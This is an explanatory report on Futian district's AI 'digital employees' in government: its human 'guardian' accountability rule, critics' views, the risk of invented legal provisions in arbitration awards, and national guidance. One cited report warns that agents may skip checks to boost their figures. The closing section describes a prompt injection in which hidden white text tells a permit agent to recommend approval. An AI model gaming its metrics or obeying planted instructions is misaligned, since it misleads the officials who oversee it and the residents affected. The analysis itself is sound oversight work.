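By June 2026 Futian had 43 types of digital employee, according to 刘. 党 describes the same 43 as scenarios and groups them into five classes. In 2025 the district reported 11 types and 240 scenarios, and in July 2026 刘 still used the figure of 240 for the original system. It is unclear from these numbers whether the system grew or shrank, because the district seems to have changed what it counts.

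One of the 43 is an office agent. It writes a work order in 10 seconds instead of five minutes, produces a first draft of meeting minutes in 10 minutes instead of two hours, and suggests how to handle an incoming document in 30 seconds instead of five minutes. The last task deserves the most caution, because the five minutes an official used to spend on it presumably included reading the document and thinking about it, and an official who gets a ready-made suggestion may do less of both.

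Another, "Fu Xiao i", answers the public's questions within 20 seconds, with a reported accuracy of about 94%. It also contacts people without being asked. A resident surnamed An said she would have forgotten that her child's medical insurance was about to lapse if she hadn't received its message. Reminders are a good use of an imperfect system because an unnecessary one wastes only a minute of the recipient's time, and someone who doesn't get one is no worse off than before, unless people come to rely on them.

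Futian's officials said in March 2026 that they would expand the agents as they validated measures of reliability and compliance. But Xiao said the same month that government departments across the country were already asking for the company's digital employees, and 党 reports that by June firms had taken Futian's products to many other places. Departments considering a purchase have Futian's figures of 82% for dispatch and 94% for public questions, but Futian has not explained how it measured either.

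## Who answers for errors: Futian's guardian rule and its critics

In September 2024, five months before the 70 digital employees started work, Futian issued its Interim Measures on "government-affairs auxiliary intelligent robots" (福田区政务辅助智能机器人管理暂行办法), which the district calls the first rules of their kind in China. A department that uses such a system must name a human "guardian" to supervise and answer for it. Li Xiaoming of the district's data bureau explained in *“AI数智员工”将带来哪些变革* that without a named person, everyone involved could shift the blame when automated work went wrong.

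The word "robot" is misleading because the measures also cover software. Futian defined a government robot as a robot or computer system that uses AI to help carry out public duties or provide public services, has "certain personality traits", and can perceive, decide and interact "semi-autonomously or fully autonomously". Futian seems to read the personality requirement loosely, since officials say every digital employee has a guardian, whereas a strict reading would exclude a tool that silently sorts complaints.

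The definition includes systems that can make decisions alone, but the measures don't allow digital employees to do so. According to Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (立法會秘書處), a digital employee is only an aid, and its output takes effect only once its guardian has confirmed it. A draft arbitration award therefore has no force until a person approves it.

The measures also adopt a common principle in Chinese administration that both whoever uses a system and whoever manages it are responsible for it. This is clear enough when one office does both, but Futian's labour arbitration court uses its assistant while the data bureau coordinates the system and a company supplies the software. The measures contain rules for the department, the guardian and the supplier, and according to Global Times they also cover procurement, ethics, technical standards and safety. None of the press accounts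 explains how to divide the blame when several parties are at fault. Gao Zeng of the data bureau told Wang more simply that the human supervisor is accountable for everything the digital employee does.

The term "guardian" (监护人) comes from family law. Under China's Civil Code, a guardian is liable for harm that a child causes, but the liability can be reduced if the guardian supervised the child properly. A similar reduction would matter to officials in Futian because it would reward careful checking even when they missed an error. The press accounts don't mention such a reduction or specify what penalty a guardian faces.

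### Three residents and the "robot employees"

Futian's human resources bureau consulted the public on draft measures for managing "intelligent robot employees". Like the September 2024 measures, the draft gave duties to a "using department" and a guardian, so it was probably an early version of them, but no document found confirms this. The bureau's table of replies (福田区人力资源局) lists comments from three residents.

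A resident surnamed Kong worried about leaks of government and personal information. The bureau pointed to the draft's requirements on data security, emergency response, source code and staff training. Another resident, surnamed Liu, asked what would happen if a robot employee got out of control and caused harm. The bureau replied that algorithm controls and training would keep the robot within a preset range, and that monitoring would detect abnormal behaviour so that people could step in. In an emergency, it said, the robot would stop or switch to a safe mode. The bureau marked Liu's comment as "adopted", although its reply describes safeguards already in the draft.

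These safeguards suit a machine that behaves strangely. A language model that invents a legal provision is operating normally within its preset range, so it would not trigger an emergency stop. The bureau's reply to the third resident, surnamed Li, is more relevant to such errors. Li feared that services would get worse, and the bureau said departments must regularly assess the quality of a robot employee's work and use the results to decide whether to keep it. This could catch a tool that is often wrong, provided the assessors check its output against the facts instead of counting documents. But each department would be assessing a tool it had chosen itself, and withdrawing the tool later would not help a resident it had already harmed.

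### "How do you define responsibility?"

When the digital employees were announced, a front-line worker asked reporters whether a program that hallucinates could understand what residents wanted, and who would be liable when something went wrong. The data bureau's answer, printed in Zhoushan Evening News, was that the guardian guides the digital employee's work and is responsible if it has a problem. That addresses liability, but the worker could reasonably still ask how a guardian is supposed to spot a hallucination.

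Zhan Jianfeng, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences professor who warned that AI can't bear responsibility, also said it lacks flexible judgment when a policy is vague or a case poses a moral dilemma. He added that rules change quickly while models need retraining and testing, so the models' answers may lag behind the rules. A knowledge base reduces this problem because staff can add a new rule without retraining the model, but they also have to remove the old one.

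Other experts asked for more preparation. Chen Jiaxi, vice-president of a Shenzhen academy for officials, wanted strict ethics reviews and data security systems. Feng Xiucheng, a researcher at Shenzhen University, recommended training a workforce that understands both government and data analysis. Wei Jianzhang, of a Shenzhen research institute on the Belt and Road Initiative, told Wang that local governments should put ethical frameworks and transparency first, so that AI does not replace human discretion. Feng's proposal would help guardians most directly. An ethics review can determine whether a department should use AI for a certain task, but guardians still have to check individual drafts.

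Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, was more positive. He told Global Times that government use of AI had not yet caused significant ethical problems and that it was wise to have rules ready before it did.

By the end of 2025, researchers close to the government were more critical. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, and Peking University published *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a report on AI agents in government. It warns that when an agent's decision harms someone, it becomes unclear how responsibility is divided among the developer, the data provider, the department running the system and the official who approved the result. It also says that some officials refuse to use AI while others trust it blindly. Several firms that sell AI to governments supported the report, so these warnings don't come from hostility to the technology.

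Its remedy, a legal principle of "final human responsibility" with AI limited to an assisting role, resembles Futian's. But CAICT and Peking University would also grade officials on how well they check important output, to prevent what they call unthinking sign-off. Such grading would require someone to re-examine a sample of approved documents, which would also show how often guardians approve drafts with mistakes in their content. Futian's published error rate, below 5%, seems to cover only document formatting.

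### An award with an invented provision

Suppose the assistant that drafts work-injury awards in four minutes cites a legal provision that doesn't exist, and the guardian confirms the draft.

How easily the guardian could have noticed depends on the kind of error. An article number higher than the law's last article is easy to spot by looking it up. A real article number with made-up content is harder to spot, because the guardian has to open the law and compare the wording. CAICT and Peking University note that models can misread legal terms such as "may" and "must not", so a provision could be almost right and still reverse the result. A repealed provision is the hardest to catch, because the guardian will find the text and may not see that it is out of date.

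If an award cites five provisions and each takes three minutes to look up, checking them takes 15 minutes. Preparing an award by hand used to take about four hours, so the office would still save more than three and a half hours. The four-minute figure is a problem mainly because a careful guardian looks slow by comparison. Software could also compare each citation with an official database of laws and highlight any mismatch, leaving the guardian more time to check the wage and disability grade.

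Habit is another obstacle. If one draft in fifty contained an invented provision and a guardian handled one award a day, bad drafts would be about ten working weeks apart. After 49 sound drafts, a guardian would naturally check the fiftieth less closely. Zheng Lei, a professor at Fudan University who studies digital government, described this tendency in a speech reported by 肖 (2026), in *郑磊：警惕人机协同从“AI助理”滑向“AI代理”*. A doctor Zheng knows was wary of a diagnostic assistant at first, but came to rely on it after it was repeatedly right. When its result differed from his, he doubted himself first. If he changed its advice, he would bear the whole responsibility, so he might eventually let its results go straight to the patient.

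This is one doctor's story, but wherever only the person who overrides the machine gets blamed, agreeing with it is the safe choice. Futian's rule formally removes this asymmetry by making the guardian responsible for the output whether or not they change it. It will work in practice only if the district treats a wrongly approved draft as seriously as a wrong correction. A guardian who approved a bad draft can say that the system is usually right and that colleagues would have done the same, but one who introduced a mistake can't use those excuses.

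Experience may also affect how well guardians catch errors. Zheng cited a study of government hotlines in which AI help saved operators 20.75 seconds per call, about 10%, and experienced operators gained more than others. In Shenzhen's trial, new staff seemed to benefit most. The two findings may concern different tasks, and both are about speed, so neither shows who is better at catching the AI's mistakes. Futian could test this by planting errors in a few practice drafts and counting how many its guardians find.

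A guardian also needs to know what to look for. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines from the research group AlgorithmWatch, Helming and Marsh found that public bodies often tell users to check AI output without specifying what the check should involve. For an award, an instruction to open every cited provision and recalculate the compensation from the original documents would be more useful than "confirm the output", which could mean only a glance at the screen.

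### What the supplier owes, and what the resident can do

DeepSeek owes the district very little, because it released R1 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that provides software "as is" and disclaims liability. Any duty to prevent invented provisions falls on the firm that built the assistant, and depends on its contract with the district and on the measures' rules for suppliers. A good contract would require the firm to check citations automatically and to log which passages the system retrieved for each draft. Without such a log, nobody could tell whether the model invented a provision, the knowledge base contained a faulty text, or an official introduced the error while editing, and the guardian would take the blame by default.

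Chinese law requires arbitrators to sign an award. If the guardian is a different official, confirming the draft is only a preliminary check, and the guardian and the arbitrator may each assume that the other has read the law.

The injured worker's remedy doesn't depend on the guardian. Under China's Labour Dispute Mediation and Arbitration Law, a worker who disagrees with an award can sue within 15 days of receiving it. The court then hears the dispute anew and can ignore the invented provision. But this safeguard requires the worker to notice the problem in time, and someone without a lawyer has little reason to suspect that an official document cites a law that doesn't exist. After the deadline, the award normally becomes binding, and punishing the guardian would not by itself correct the sum.

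It would help to tell residents that AI drafted the award and which passages it relied on. That would be a practical form of the transparency Wei Jianzhang asked for, and it would give the worker a reason to have the citations checked within the 15 days.

### The national guidance

In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission issued the national guidelines on large models that CSET translated. The agencies call the guidelines a "basic reference" for departments, and the guidelines set no penalties of their own. Like Futian's measures, they limit AI to a supporting role. The agencies also tell departments to display risk warnings, label what a model writes, test systems before launch and regularly audit the logs. The guidelines don't specify whether the label must stay on a document that an official has edited and issued.

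The guidelines are more flexible about checking than Futian's rule. They require strict content review for public services, but departments can choose suitable methods, including human review, automatic filters and having several models check each other. Cross-checking takes little effort and catches many random fabrications, though two models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

Futian's stricter rule is hard to reconcile with some of its own tools. Its public assistant, "Fu Xiao i", answers within 20 seconds at any hour, which leaves no time for a guardian to confirm each reply. A wrong answer could cause a resident to miss a deadline, though the district may consider that an answer doesn't "take effect" in the way an award does. A guardian could more easily confirm complaint dispatches. The system dispatches roughly 178 requests a day, which would take one person an hour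 and a half to confirm at 30 seconds each. But requests that arrive at night would have to wait until morning, and 刘 reports that the system dispatches around the clock. Either the guardian has approved the tool in general or the district doesn't follow the rule strictly.

The guidelines advise lower-level governments, including city districts, to share the models of the governments above them. If Futian followed this advice, a guardian there would answer for a model that the city or province had chosen and could update without asking.

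### What a guardian confirms when an agent acts

A guardian can confirm output most easily when a system produces one text and then waits. Futian's 2026 agents instead carry out a series of steps, and according to Wei they can work on several tasks at once, correct their own errors and store experience for later use. The guardian's review that 党 describes for studies of complaints makes sense even if the guardian sees only the end of a long process, because a study affects no one until an official acts on it.

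When an agent sends messages or changes records, some of its steps take effect before the task is finished. Confirming only the final result may therefore be too late, but if the guardian confirms every step, the agent saves little time. A workable compromise would be for the agent to pause before any step that is hard to undo, such as notifying a business that its application has failed, and for the guardian to check a sample of the rest.

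CAICT and Peking University argue that agents handle so many cases so quickly that traditional human review is no longer realistic, and that an agent told to maximise speed or satisfaction may skip necessary checks to improve its figures. They also call for humans to bear final responsibility, but an official would then answer for work that nobody could fully review. They propose mandatory human review for high-risk matters, which is more realistic than reviewing everything, but someone still has to decide in advance which matters are high-risk.

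National policy has started to separate decisions that only people may make from those an agent may make alone or with the user's authorisation. Three departments set out this distinction in their 2026 opinions on the use of agents, which also name 19 typical uses, according to the Xinhua report *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (周, 王 and 李, 2026). For a hygiene permit in Futian, this could mean that the agent downloads and compares documents alone, but only an official can refuse the application.

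The same Xinhua article, which the Cyberspace Administration republished in November 2026, credits OpenClaw with starting that year's enthusiasm for agents. It lists privacy leaks, actions beyond an agent's authority and loss of control among the risks holding back wider use of agents, but does not attribute these risks to OpenClaw in particular. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that security research on open-source agent frameworks has found stolen credentials, leaks of company data and prompt injection.

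In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An applicant for a hygiene permit could, for example, put white text on a white page telling the agent to recommend approval. If the attack worked, the guardian would receive a tidy, favourable report and might not see the hidden text even after opening the original document. Under the national guidelines, departments should detect and intercept such attacks, which is a job for the data bureau and the supplier. As Gao describes the rule, the guardian would still be accountable for the result.
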